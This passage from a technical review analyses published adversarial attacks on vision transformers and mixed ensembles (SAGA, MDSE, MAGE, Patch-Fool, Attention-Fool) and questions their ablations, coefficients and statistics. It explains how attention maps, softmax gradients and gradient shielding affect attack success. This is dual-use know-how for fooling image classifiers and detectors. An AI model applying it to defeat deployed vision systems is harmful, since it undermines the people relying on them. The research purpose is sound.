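$$\phi_v > \frac{c_k\,|g_k|}{c_v\,|g_v|}.$$

In the example, the ratio on the right-hand side is 0.5. If map values range from 0.1 to 0.9, the map can affect the outcome only at pixels where the ratio is also in that range. If the convolutional gradient, after weighting, is larger than the transformer's, it prevails at every pixel of such a map.

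Doubling every score in the map has the same effect as doubling $c_v$, and a uniform map only rescales $c_v$. So rollout can contribute to SAGA only through how its scores vary across the image. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues found rollout far more even than the plain gradient, which suggests that this variation may be small. If rollout scores vary by a factor of two across a photograph while brightness varies by a factor of ten, the weights in SAGA mostly reflect brightness.

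It is also unclear why the variation should help. Where the transformer hardly responds to a pixel, $|g_v|$ is already small and the other model's gradient dominates without the map. Low attention at that pixel reduces the transformer's influence further. For the map to improve the attack, attention has to provide information that the gradient at the current step does not. For instance, it might mark regions where the gradient is noisy from step to step but the transformer is vulnerable to a larger change. Mahmood and colleagues introduce the map as an additional term specific to transformers and do not argue for this or any other mechanism.

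### The experiment and its coefficients

Mahmood and colleagues tested SAGA on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The perturbation budget was $\epsilon = 0.031$ for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.062 for ImageNet. The ensemble for each dataset contained ViT-Large and a large BiT model. Averaged over the random choice of model, SAGA's success rates were 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

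SAGA beat two simpler baseline attacks on every dataset. "Single MIM" used the momentum method on one model, in whichever version transferred best. "Basic" added the two gradients without coefficients or a map.

SAGA's lead over the single-model attack was probably modest on CIFAR-10. The momentum method fooled ViT-Large on 94.1% of images, and the best transfer rate to the BiT model was 44.7%. Averaging the two rates as before gives about 69%, five points below SAGA. The same calculation gives about 73% on CIFAR-100 and 63.15% on ImageNet, where the gap to SAGA is much wider.

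An appendix lists the coefficients, with the robust accuracy of each model under SAGA:

| Ensemble with ViT-Large | Transformer coefficient | Network coefficient | Transformer | Network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, BiT | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.3% | 38.3% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 15.0% |
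| CIFAR-100, BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, BiT | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet, BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.7% | 0.2% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet, BiT | 0.99 | 0.01 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% |

The tuned CIFAR rows match the success rates in the main text, but the ImageNet row does not. Its average robust accuracy of 12.7% corresponds to a success rate of 87.3%, which is 4.5 points below the 91.8% in the main text. The two success rates may come from different runs.

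The equal-weight row for CIFAR-100 also looks wrong. In that row, the attack fools the transformer almost completely and leaves the BiT model largely intact. Raising the transformer's coefficient should then have increased the BiT model's robust accuracy, but it fell from 48.9% to 14.5%. Swapping the two entries would make the row consistent with the other BiT ensembles without changing the average, which matters most here.

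Equal coefficients do not give the models equal influence on the attack. On CIFAR-10, they left the transformer with a robust accuracy of 94.9%, so the attack was almost entirely on the BiT model. Giving the transformer about 5,000 times the BiT model's coefficient balanced the two and cut average robust accuracy from 47.5% to 26.0%. On ImageNet, a ratio of 99 to 1 cut average robust accuracy from 28.5% to 12.7%.

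The rollout map may cause part of the imbalance. Its scores sum to 1, so in a model with 197 tokens they average about 0.005, and multiplying by them shrinks the transformer's gradient about 200-fold unless the program rescales the scores first. But the size of the gradients themselves must matter much more. When ResNet-164 replaced the BiT model, the tuned ratio went from about 5,000 to 1 in favour of the transformer to 99 to 1 against it, a change of almost 500,000-fold with the same transformer in both ensembles. The gradient of the usual classification loss almost vanishes when a model is very confident of the correct class, so models that differ in confidence can have gradients of very different sizes. An attacker could avoid most of the hand-tuning by dividing each model's gradient by the sum of its absolute values, as the momentum method does for gradients from successive steps.

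### The missing comparison

SAGA differs from the Basic attack in two ways, its map and its coefficients. For CIFAR-10 and the BiT ensemble, the average robust accuracies are:

| | Equal coefficients | Tuned coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| With the map | 47.5% | 26.0% |
| Without the map | Basic attack, in a chart only | no published figure |

The top row shows that tuning added 21.5 points with the map in place. The published comparison is between the untuned attack without the map (bottom left) and the tuned attack with it (top right), so it combines the gain from tuning with any effect of the map. Separating the two would require the bottom right cell, an attack with tuned coefficients and no map.

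That ablation cannot simply reuse the coefficients from the top right cell. Removing the map also removes its average value from the transformer's gradient, which upsets the balance between the models. An attack without the map could then do badly for a reason unrelated to attention. A fair test would tune each version separately, with the same number of trials and on images not used in the final test.

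Two further versions of the attack would show where any gain comes from. One would use the image $x$ alone as the weight, to measure the effect of brightness. The other would shuffle the rollout scores among the patches, which keeps their distribution but destroys their link to the image. If the shuffled map worked as well as the real one, the gain would come from uneven weights in general, not from information about where the transformer attends.

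The difference might be small, so the experiment has to be designed to detect it. At a robust accuracy of 26% on 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so two versions tested on separate samples would have to differ by about four points to be convincing. Running both on the same images and counting those on which only one succeeds could detect a smaller gap. The attack without the map also has to be strong. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that rounding errors in the softmax can weaken standard gradient attacks on these models, and proposes a correction. Mahmood and colleagues released their CIFAR-10 code, so setting every value in the map to one would take little programming.

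### Coefficients that adjust themselves

SAGA's most obvious weakness is its hand-set coefficients, which its first successor was designed to remove. In *Securing the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked ensembles that include spiking neural networks, whose neurons either emit a pulse or stay silent, which saves energy on suitable hardware. This all-or-nothing step has no useful derivative, so an attacker must substitute the derivative of a smooth curve, called a "surrogate gradient". Xu and colleagues named their attack Auto-SAGA in the first version of the paper. In a later version, they extended it to choose among several surrogate gradients at each step and renamed it the Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack (MDSE).

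MDSE keeps SAGA's blended sum and its rollout term. For models that are not transformers, a matrix of ones takes the map's place. After each step, the attack updates the coefficient $c_m$ of every model $m$ by

$$c_m \leftarrow c_m - r\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial c_m},$$

where $r$ is a learning rate and $F$ measures how far the correct class leads the strongest wrong class in the model's output. Lowering $F$ brings the image closer to misclassification. The coefficients affect the image only through the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Xu and colleagues replace that derivative with a smooth bump, $\sigma\,\mathrm{sech}^2(\sigma u)$, where $\sigma$ sets its width.

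In SAGA each coefficient is a single number, but in MDSE it is an array with a separate value for each colour channel of each pixel in each image. This makes the map largely redundant, because the attack uses only the product of coefficient and map, and adjusting the coefficient at each pixel can produce any product that a positive map could give. If a pixel has coefficient $c$ and map value $\beta$, its effective weight is $w = c\beta$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $c$ contains one factor of $\beta$, and converting the change in $c$ to a change in $w$ adds another. So $w$ changes at a rate proportional to $\beta^2$, other things being equal. The map therefore sets the starting weights and how fast they adapt. A pixel with a map value of 0.9 adapts 81 times as fast as one with 0.1, but both can reach the same weight.

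Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the same image fools both models of a pair. These are some of their results for ViT-Large paired with a spiking network:

| Dataset and spiking network | Best momentum attack on one model | SAGA | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 12.5% | 23.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.7% | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 28.3% | 74.5% | 78.9% |
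| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 33.9% | 70.0% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 66.1% | 73.7% | 97.3% |

The gaps on CIFAR-10 are very large, but Xu and colleagues ran SAGA with both coefficients at 0.5, a setting that Mahmood and colleagues had already shown to work badly. In the earlier CIFAR-10 results, the transformer withstood 94.9% of the attacked images when the coefficients were equal, so SAGA fooled both it and the BiT model on at most 5.1%. With tuned coefficients, the two models withstood 27.3% and 24.7%, so SAGA fooled both on at least 48.0%, an increase of more than 40 points. A tuned SAGA might close much of the gap to MDSE, though using one pair of coefficients for all images would probably still work less well than adapting them to each image.

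The comparison cannot measure the value of attention, because both attacks use the attention map on pairs that include a transformer and neither uses it on other pairs. Nine of the 13 CIFAR-10 pairs have no transformer. On those nine, the average success rate rose from 52.7% with SAGA to 92.6% with MDSE, so large gains evidently don't require a map. For example, SAGA fooled both a convolutional BiT model and a spiking VGG-16 on 30.2% of images, while MDSE fooled both on 98.0%.

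Xu and colleagues combined momentum with random changes to the input, such as resizing, and summed the gradients of both target models. Against a convolutional VGG-16 and a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 40 steps, this attack succeeded on 86.6% of images, compared with 26.6% for SAGA and 90.4% for MDSE. On ImageNet, with 19 steps and a budget of 0.031, the rates were 99.4%, 69.8% and 99.7%, respectively. The older attack came within four points of MDSE on both datasets, using fixed coefficients and no attention map. Neither model was a transformer, but the result suggests that any baseline for SAGA should include momentum and varied inputs.

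The ablations in *Securing the Spike* concern the surrogate gradients. For one pair of spiking networks trained to resist attacks, using seven surrogates instead of one raised MDSE's success rate from 23.2% to 29.7%. For five other such pairs, the gain on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 2 to 24.5 points. These experiments do not test rollout, because both networks in each pair are spiking networks and the map is therefore a matrix of ones in every case.

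The main MDSE tests also pair transformers only with spiking networks, leaving out the ensemble for which Mahmood and colleagues designed SAGA, a transformer with an ordinary convolutional network. It would be useful to test whether the adaptive coefficients beat 74.0% on the original CIFAR-10 pair, both with and without the map.

### Randomised and voting defences

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, carried the same term into an attack on defences that alter the image at random before classifying it. The gradient at one such alteration may be a poor guide to the next, so their Multi-Agent Gradient Expectation attack (MAGE) averages the gradient over several random alterations. It also adds momentum. In simplified form, the blended gradient at step $t$ is

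$$G_t = \gamma\,G_{t-1} + \sum_m c_m\,\phi_m \odot \bar{g}_m,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much past steps count and $\bar{g}_m$ is the gradient of model $m$, averaged over alterations if the defence is random. As in MDSE, $\phi_m$ is the rollout map for a transformer and all ones for anything else, and the coefficients adapt at each step. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.5$, four random alterations and 40 steps.

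With momentum, a rollout map that changes during the attack can affect the steps even against a single transformer. The effect is limited at $\gamma = 0.5$ because the influence of older steps fades quickly.

Rathbun and colleagues tested MAGE mainly as one option in a game between an attacker and a defender, who can each mix several strategies at random. The attacker's best mixtures tended to include MAGE or its variant, aimed at two defences with different architectures. This is consistent with the transfer results, because a perturbation that fools one model of each type is more likely to fool the others. The result supports attacking several models at once, whether or not the attack uses attention.

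MAGE performed poorly when a third model was added. Against an undefended ResNet-164, ViT-Large and spiking network together, it left robust accuracies of 63.3%, 31.6% and 45.5%, and a combined vote of the three classified 54.6% of the attacked images correctly. Each of the three is easy to attack individually. When their gradients are summed, two can outweigh the third at a pixel, and a single perturbation has to work against all three models within the same small budget. A rollout map affects only the transformer's term in that sum.

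Changing the attack's objective made far more difference than any weighting could be expected to. Some defences report an image as adversarial when their models disagree. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, one such defence, using ViT-Large and a BiT model, withstood 85.3% of MAGE's images. MAGE often fooled both models, but into choosing different wrong classes. The variant MAGE-D first runs MAGE and notes which wrong classes the models choose. If the defence holds, it attacks again with each of those classes as a target for all the models. This reduced robust accuracy to 0.0%. Both attacks contain the rollout term, so the whole improvement came from making the models choose the same wrong class.

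Rathbun and colleagues do not compare MAGE with SAGA, and their comparisons vary the target and the number of models but keep the map. Auto-SAGA, MDSE and MAGE therefore all use SAGA's rollout term without an experiment showing that it helps. The term may have been kept for convenience, since rollout takes little compute and a published attack is a natural starting point for the next one.

### Without access to the gradients

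SAGA requires the weights of every model in the ensemble. Mahmood and colleagues found that the mixed ensemble was more robust than single models against attackers without those weights. They first tried RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label and adjusts the perturbation over up to 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, ViT-Large alone kept a robust accuracy of only 14.5%, and the BiT model 3.7%. Combining the two model types raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet.

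Some of this gain may come from choosing the model at random rather than from the differences between the models. RayS searches for the point where the label changes, which is harder to find when the ensemble can return different labels for the same query. An attacker might do better by repeating each query and averaging the answers, but would need more queries.

The second black-box attack labelled the whole CIFAR-10 training set by querying the defence, trained a surrogate on those labels and attacked the surrogate with the momentum method. The ensemble kept a robust accuracy of 57%, 26.2 points better than a single model. The attack's success depended heavily on the surrogate. In a smaller trial against ViT-Large alone, with a tenth of the training data, robust accuracy was 92.4% when the surrogate transformer started from random weights and 53.0% when it had been pretrained on a large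 image collection. An attacker could also run a blended attack on several surrogates of different types. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) continues work on ensembles of this kind.

Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, tried to withhold gradients from an attacker who has the model. Their setting is federated learning, in which many devices each hold a copy of a model they train together, so a dishonest participant can prepare perturbations on its own device and use them against the others. Pelta runs the model's first few operations inside a protected area of the device's processor, so the attacker can compute gradients back to the edge of that area but not to the pixels.

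They tested this defence against SAGA on CIFAR-10 with ViT-Large and the same type of BiT model. They used the coefficients from the tuned row above, 0.0002 for the BiT model and the rest for the transformer, and multiplied the map by the current adversarial image at each step. Where the shield blocked the pixel gradient, the attacker used a randomly chosen filter to enlarge the last available gradient to the size of the image. The table gives robust accuracies averaged over ten attacks on 1,000 images.

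| Shielded model | ViT-Large | BiT | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| ViT-Large only | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.7% |
| BiT only | 14.1% | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The first row is close to the 26.0% that Mahmood and colleagues reported, with only ten steps per attack. Shielding one model protects it but makes the other more vulnerable, because the attack no longer has to balance the two. With both shielded, the ensemble did about as well as under random noise, which left it at 98.9%.

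These results do not show that the defence would stop a determined attacker. Hiding a gradient does not remove the model's weaknesses, and Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a substitute for the hidden operations or start from the first layers of publicly available models. The shield covered 0.35% of ViT-Large and a much smaller share of the BiT model, so an attacker would have little to reconstruct.

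In the shielded runs, the protected part of the transformer ended where the model adds the position vectors to the tokens, before the first attention layer. The attacker could therefore still read every attention matrix and compute the full rollout map, yet ViT-Large kept a robust accuracy above 99%. Rollout scores are never negative, so an attacker cannot use them to decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel. SAGA takes the direction of each pixel change entirely from the gradients.

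## Experiments on choosing which patches to perturb

In a patch attack, the attacker must choose which patch to perturb before using the gradient to compute the perturbation. Researchers can therefore easily measure how much an attention map helps by changing only the rule for picking the patch and comparing the results. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Patch-Fool* and found that choosing patches by attention beat choosing them at random by one to three percentage points.

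### How Patch-Fool picks a patch

Patch-Fool may change the pixels of one patch by any amount and must leave the rest of the image alone. To pick the patch, it adds up the attention that each token receives in layer 5:

$$s_j = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} (W_{5,h})_{ij},$$

where $W_{5,h}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in that layer, and $i$ runs over the tokens that attend to token $j$. The attack perturbs the patch with the highest score, or the top two, three or four if the budget allows.

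Unlike rollout, this map uses a single layer and counts attention from all tokens equally instead of starting from the class token. In the three-token example, the uncorrected attention rows of layer 1 are $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$, $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$. The columns add up to 0.5 for the class token, 1.6 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$, so Patch-Fool would perturb $a$.

Half of that 1.6 is the weight $a$ gives itself. Fu and colleagues describe the score as a token's contribution to other tokens, but their sum includes self-attention. They also report that more complex patterns appear alongside the diagonal of the attention matrix, which holds the self-weights, only after layer 6. The layer-5 score may therefore partly rank patches by how much they attend to themselves, which doesn't show how much they influence the rest of the image.

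### Attention, gradients and chance

Fu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which patches to perturb, using 2,500 random ImageNet validation images. The rules chose patches by attention score, by the average absolute gradient over a patch's pixels, or at random. Each rule was followed by the same attack, which took 250 steps to raise only the classification loss. The targets were three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone, and three ResNets, which have no attention map. The table gives robust accuracy with one perturbed patch.

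| Model | Random | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| DeiT-Small | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| DeiT-Base | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | – |

Attention did best on all three transformers, but its lead over random choice is not large compared with the sampling error. The gaps are 1.2 points for DeiT-Tiny, 1.2 for DeiT-Small and 2.6 for DeiT-Base. If each figure came from a separate sample, the standard errors of these gaps would be about 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2 points, which makes the gaps roughly 2.0, 1.6 and 2.2 standard errors. The DeiT-Small result could easily be chance, and the other two are borderline. Attention probably has a real advantage, since it led on all three models, but these are not independent tests because the models saw the same images.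 The published totals don't allow a more precise, image-by-image comparison.

Even if the advantage is real, it accounts for little of the attack's effect. DeiT-Base classifies about 82% of unaltered images correctly. Perturbing one random patch lowers its accuracy by 57 percentage points, and choosing the patch by attention lowers it by another 2.6. For DeiT-Small, the drops are 72 and 1.2 points. With two patches, DeiT-Base's accuracy falls to 2.22% under random choice and 1.32% under attention. With four patches, it falls to 0.04% under all three rules.

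The gradient rule did worse than random choice on DeiT-Small by 4.3 points, more than five standard errors. A gradient ranking is reliable only for small changes, and Patch-Fool replaces the whole patch. The same rule beat random choice by 8 to 9 points on the ResNets, possibly because a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring regions, so a patch far from the object has less influence, while in a transformer any patch can affect every token from the first layer.

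A white-box attacker can also try more than one patch. Attacking one random patch of DeiT-Base leaves a robust accuracy of 24.76%. If success at different positions were independent, attacking a second random patch whenever the first failed would lower this to about $0.2476^2 = 6\%$. The true figure must be higher because some images are harder to attack than others, but it could still be well below the 22.12% obtained with a single patch chosen by attention. The attention map would then save computing time more than it would raise the success rate.

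### Early and late layers

Fu and colleagues chose layer 5 because tokens in later layers have mixed too much to stand for their own patches. They tested this on DeiT-Base by computing the score from each layer in turn:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 21.27% | 23.96% | 23.00% | 22.48% | 21.03% | 21.67% |

| Layer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
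| Robust accuracy | 27.56% | 28.04% | 27.80% | 28.04% | 28.08% | 27.48% |

The first six layers average 22.2% and the last six 27.8%, a difference far larger than the sampling error. The abrupt change after layer 6 fits the mixing explanation, since the attention patterns also change there.

Mixing alone would make a late map about as good a guide as random choice, but every late layer did about three points worse than the 24.76% for random choice. Attention in those layers must therefore favour patches that are poor targets. These might be the background patches whose tokens some large models reuse to store information, although Darcet and colleagues found those in the later DeiT-III, not in the DeiT models tested here. An attacker who uses a last-layer map, the kind that many visualisation programs display, may do worse than one who picks patches at random.

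Results also vary between runs. Layer 5 gives 21.03% in this table and 22.12% in the comparison of the three rules, apparently for the same setting. This 1.1-point difference is nearly as large as attention's advantage on DeiT-Tiny or DeiT-Small. Layer 5 was also the best of twelve layers on these images, so its advantage on new images is likely to be slightly smaller.

Rollout, which corrects for mixing, may resemble the early-layer maps more than the late ones, because the upper layers have little effect on a rollout matrix once it has collapsed. Each row of a collapsed matrix is close to the average row, whose entries are the column sums divided by the number of tokens. A collapsed map therefore measures attention received from all tokens, as $s_j$ does, but accumulated over many layers. One more row of results in this experiment could have shown whether rollout picks better patches than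 layer 5.

### Rewarding attention to the patch

Patch-Fool can also use attention after it has chosen the patch. It adds a second term to the loss, the total attention that the patch receives in every layer, multiplied by 0.002. A perturbed patch should do more damage if other tokens attend to it more.

The two aims can conflict. Let $g$ be the gradient of the classification loss and $a_\ell$ the gradient of the attention that the patch receives in layer $\ell$. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, following $a_\ell$ undoes some of the progress along $g$. In that case, Fu and colleagues remove the opposing part:

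$$a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell - \frac{g \cdot a_\ell}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

With $g = (1, 0)$ and $a_\ell = (-3, 1)$, for example, the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$, which still attracts attention but no longer works against misclassification. Robust accuracies for DeiT-Base show how much this correction matters:

| Loss | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 22.12% | 1.32% | 0.16% |
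| Attention added, conflicts left in | 63.46% | 16.11% | 1.96% |
| Attention added, conflicts removed | 18.95% | 1.00% | 0.08% |

Simply adding the attention term to the classification loss ruins the one-patch attack. DeiT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads and 197 tokens, so the term could reach 0.002 × 12 × 12 × 197 ≈ 57 if every token attended only to the patch. The classification loss is usually much smaller, so the optimiser can increase the objective more by attracting attention to the patch than by causing an error. Once the conflicts between the two terms are removed, the attention term lowers robust accuracy by 3.2 points, about 2.8 standard errors, which is slightly more than the drop from choosing the patch by attention on the same model.

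### Why gradients through the softmax are weak

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explained why, in practice, the gradient of the classification loss loses the effect of attracting attention. In theory, the gradient includes that effect if attracting attention helps to cause an error, so adding an attention term to the loss should be unnecessary.

A change to the image affects an attention head's output by changing both the values, which the head averages, and the attention weights used for the averaging. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the sizes of the corresponding parts of the gradient. In most layers of the ViT and DeiT models, the part that goes through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that goes through the values. The difference narrowed in the last layers. In layer 12 of ViT-Base, for instance, the median ratio was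 0.25. An ordinary gradient attack therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants and works mainly by changing the values.

The cause is the softmax. If a token has weight $w$, its weight changes with its score at a rate of $w(1-w)$. Raising a patch's score by 6.9 is enough to bring its weight from 0.001 to one half, because each extra point multiplies the odds by $e$. But the rate at the starting point is only about 0.001, and extrapolating from it wrongly suggests that the score would have to rise by 500. A weight close to 1 also has a tiny gradient, so a head that already attends firmly to one patch is hard to redirect by following the gradient.

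Patch-Fool's attention term has the same weakness because it adds up weights after the softmax. Attention-Fool, the attack that Lovisotto and colleagues built, uses the scores before the softmax. For each head it maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{q_i \cdot k_p}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_p$ is the key of the perturbed patch and $n$ is the number of tokens. The derivative with respect to each score is $1/n$, however small the weight is.

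The attack combines the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, so it can concentrate on those easiest to redirect. It also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. Without this step, heads with long vectors dominate, and ViT-Base's robust accuracy is 81.6% instead of 0.1%. A second version of the loss uses only the class token's query, since the prediction comes from that token.

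One patch can attract most of a head's attention because the queries tend to lie close together, at some distance from the keys. Moving a single key towards the cluster of queries then raises its score with nearly all of them. Training makes this easier by increasing the norms of the matrices that compute the scores. In the first layer of DeiT-Base, the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 175, compared with 0.8 at random initialisation.

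### What Attention-Fool gains

Lovisotto and colleagues always put the patch in the top left corner. They used a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 1,000 ImageNet images and optimised it with projected gradient descent for 250 steps. The patch covered 0.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-by-384-pixel one. The table gives robust accuracies.

| Loss | ViT-Base | ViT-Base, 384 pixels | DeiT-Base | DeiT-Base, 384 pixels |
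|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Classification | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| Classification and class token's attention | 2.6% | 13.0% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| Classification, with momentum | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| The same, and all tokens' attention | 0.1% | 2.5% | 19.3% | 39.8% |
| The same, and class token's attention | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 40.6% |

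The attention loss clearly helps on the larger-image ViT-Base, where adding it to momentum lowers robust accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. On DeiT-Base the gain is 3.7 points, about 2.3 standard errors, and on the larger-image DeiT-Base it is within the noise. Momentum alone lowers robust accuracy by 10 to 19 points on all four models. Compared with an attack without momentum, the attention loss would have seemed to add 10.9 points on ViT-Base, but with momentum only 3.1 points remain to be gained.

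Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's loss with the patch in the same corner and the same optimiser and momentum. Accuracy under attack was 17.5% on ViT-Base and 52.9% on DeiT-Base, so the attack was much weaker than with the classification loss alone. This fits the explanation about the softmax, but the results also closely resemble those Fu and colleagues got without removing gradient conflicts. If Lovisotto and colleagues' version of the loss also left out that step, or if the step works less well with sign-based updates, the comparison overstates how much worse it is to use attention weights after the softmax.

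Early layers were best for choosing a patch, but applying the attention loss only to layer 2 of DeiT-Base left a robust accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 18.4% for layer 8 and 19.3% for all layers together. The best layer varied from model to model, so an attacker who wants to redirect attention needs to know which layers to target.

Attention-Fool shows that attention scores can provide information that the usual gradient misses. It differentiates the scores with respect to the image, which shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Rollout and the layer-5 score don't show which way to change a pixel, and these results give no evidence that either map contains the information the gradient misses.

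### Underflow

The softmax can also lose gradients through rounding. If one score exceeds another by more than about 104, the smaller weight becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and no gradient passes through it. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Jain and Dutta measured the gap between the two highest scores in a normally trained ViT-B/16. In the last layer, some of these gaps were in the hundreds.

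Their remedy multiplies the scores in each layer by a factor between $10^{-7}$ and 1 before the softmax. They choose the factors that change the model's internal features most, then run an existing attack on the rescaled model. They tested this on ViT-B/16 models trained on adversarial images, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, rescaling lowered robust accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0% on CIFAR-10, from 30.0% to 27.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 29.8% to 26.1% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the original attack was still weaker than the rescaled one when run for 1,000 steps.

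Rescaling also changes the model, lowering its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 87.43% to 87.31%. This suggests that Jain and Dutta scored the attacked images on the rescaled model. A cleaner test would compute the perturbation on the rescaled model and count only the original model's errors.

One of the simpler trials multiplies all attention scores by 0.0001, which should make attention nearly uniform in every layer unless the scores differ by thousands. Yet accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by only 1.2 points. If that figure is right, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly depends on its attention patterns, and a map of them would be a poor guide to what its predictions depend on.

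Correcting a numerical fault made a difference of about three points here, as much as Patch-Fool gained from choosing patches by attention. The fault doesn't undermine Patch-Fool's comparison of the three rules, because all three used the same loss. But when an attack adds an attention term to the loss and beats a plain gradient descent baseline by a few points, the term may be making up for lost gradients rather than adding information about the image.

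### Evidence from object detectors

In *Corrupting Attention* (August 2026), Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues tested the effect of the softmax on detection transformers, which find and label the objects in an image. They attacked DETR on the 5,000 validation images of the COCO dataset, letting every pixel change by up to 8/255 and taking ten steps. Their attack pushes the attention of tokens inside detected objects towards a false pattern, for example by making it uniform or by reversing the order of the scores, and does not use the detector's loss.

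The attack was run once on the attention scores before the softmax and once on the weights after it. The measure is mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it places them, on a scale from 0 to 100. DETR scores 42.1 on unaltered images and 39.9 on images with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation.

| False pattern | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
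|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.97 | 7.96 |
| Reversed order | 1.28 | 7.45 |

The attack is much stronger when it works before the softmax, as Lovisotto and colleagues would predict. It takes the sign of its gradient and has only one term in its loss, so shrinking the whole gradient by a factor of 20 would change nothing. The softmax must therefore weaken the attack by shrinking the gradient unevenly, so that tokens with very small weights contribute almost nothing to the direction of the step.

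The strongest earlier attack with the same budget, which maximises the detector's loss, left DETR at 4.1. Both versions that work after the softmax did worse, so whether an attack on attention beats an ordinary one can depend on whether it works before or after the softmax. Jayasundara and colleagues also found that attacking the last of the six encoder layers worked best, leaving DETR at 0.97, compared with 7.36 for the third. Their attack selected tokens using the detector's boxes instead of an attention map, and a detector's encoder feeds a second network instead of a class token, so the numbers don't apply to classifiers.

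Lovisotto and colleagues had already attacked DETR with a visible patch of 64 by 64 pixels on 100 images. For the version with the largest effect, precision fell from 54.4 to 31.8 when the attack used only the detector's loss, and to 2.1 when it also used attention scores from the first encoder layer. The scores alone worked as well as the combination.

### How much the position matters

An attention map can help choose a patch's position only if some positions are much better than others. Lovisotto and colleagues repeated their experiment with the patch moved from the corner of the image to the centre. With momentum and the classification loss, this lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, but ViT-Base's only fell from 3.1% to 2.4%, and DeiT-Base's rose from 16.8% to 20.9%. Without momentum, DeiT-Base's robust accuracy was 8.2 points lower with the patch in the corner than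 in the centre. Corners of photographs are usually background, so a map of what the model relies on should rank them low.

In both these figures and Patch-Fool's, position matters less for transformers than for convolutional networks, at least when the attacker can rewrite the patch for each position. Position matters more when the perturbation stays the same. Fu and colleagues optimised a perturbation for the central patch of 128 images, then moved it to other positions. It still worked on neighbouring patches but had little effect on distant ones.

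The patch's position may also matter more when the perturbation is tightly limited. If each pixel of the patch may change by at most 8/255, a one-patch attack leaves DeiT-Small with 66.83% accuracy, so a better choice of patch could lower accuracy much further than it could from 6.25%. The gradient should also be a better guide under this limit. Fu and colleagues did not compare the three rules in this setting.

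Their sparse attack hints that narrowing the search can help. It may change 0.5% of the pixels, about 250, spread over a given number of patches. On DeiT-Base, robust accuracy was 24.24% when all the changed pixels had to lie in one patch, 1.68% with 16 patches and 4.81% with no restriction. The unrestricted attack could have used the same 16 patches, so its search evidently missed a better solution. The 16-patch attack may have done better because attention selected good patches, or because restricting the search to any 16 patches would have made it easier. Attacking 16 random patches would distinguish the two explanations.

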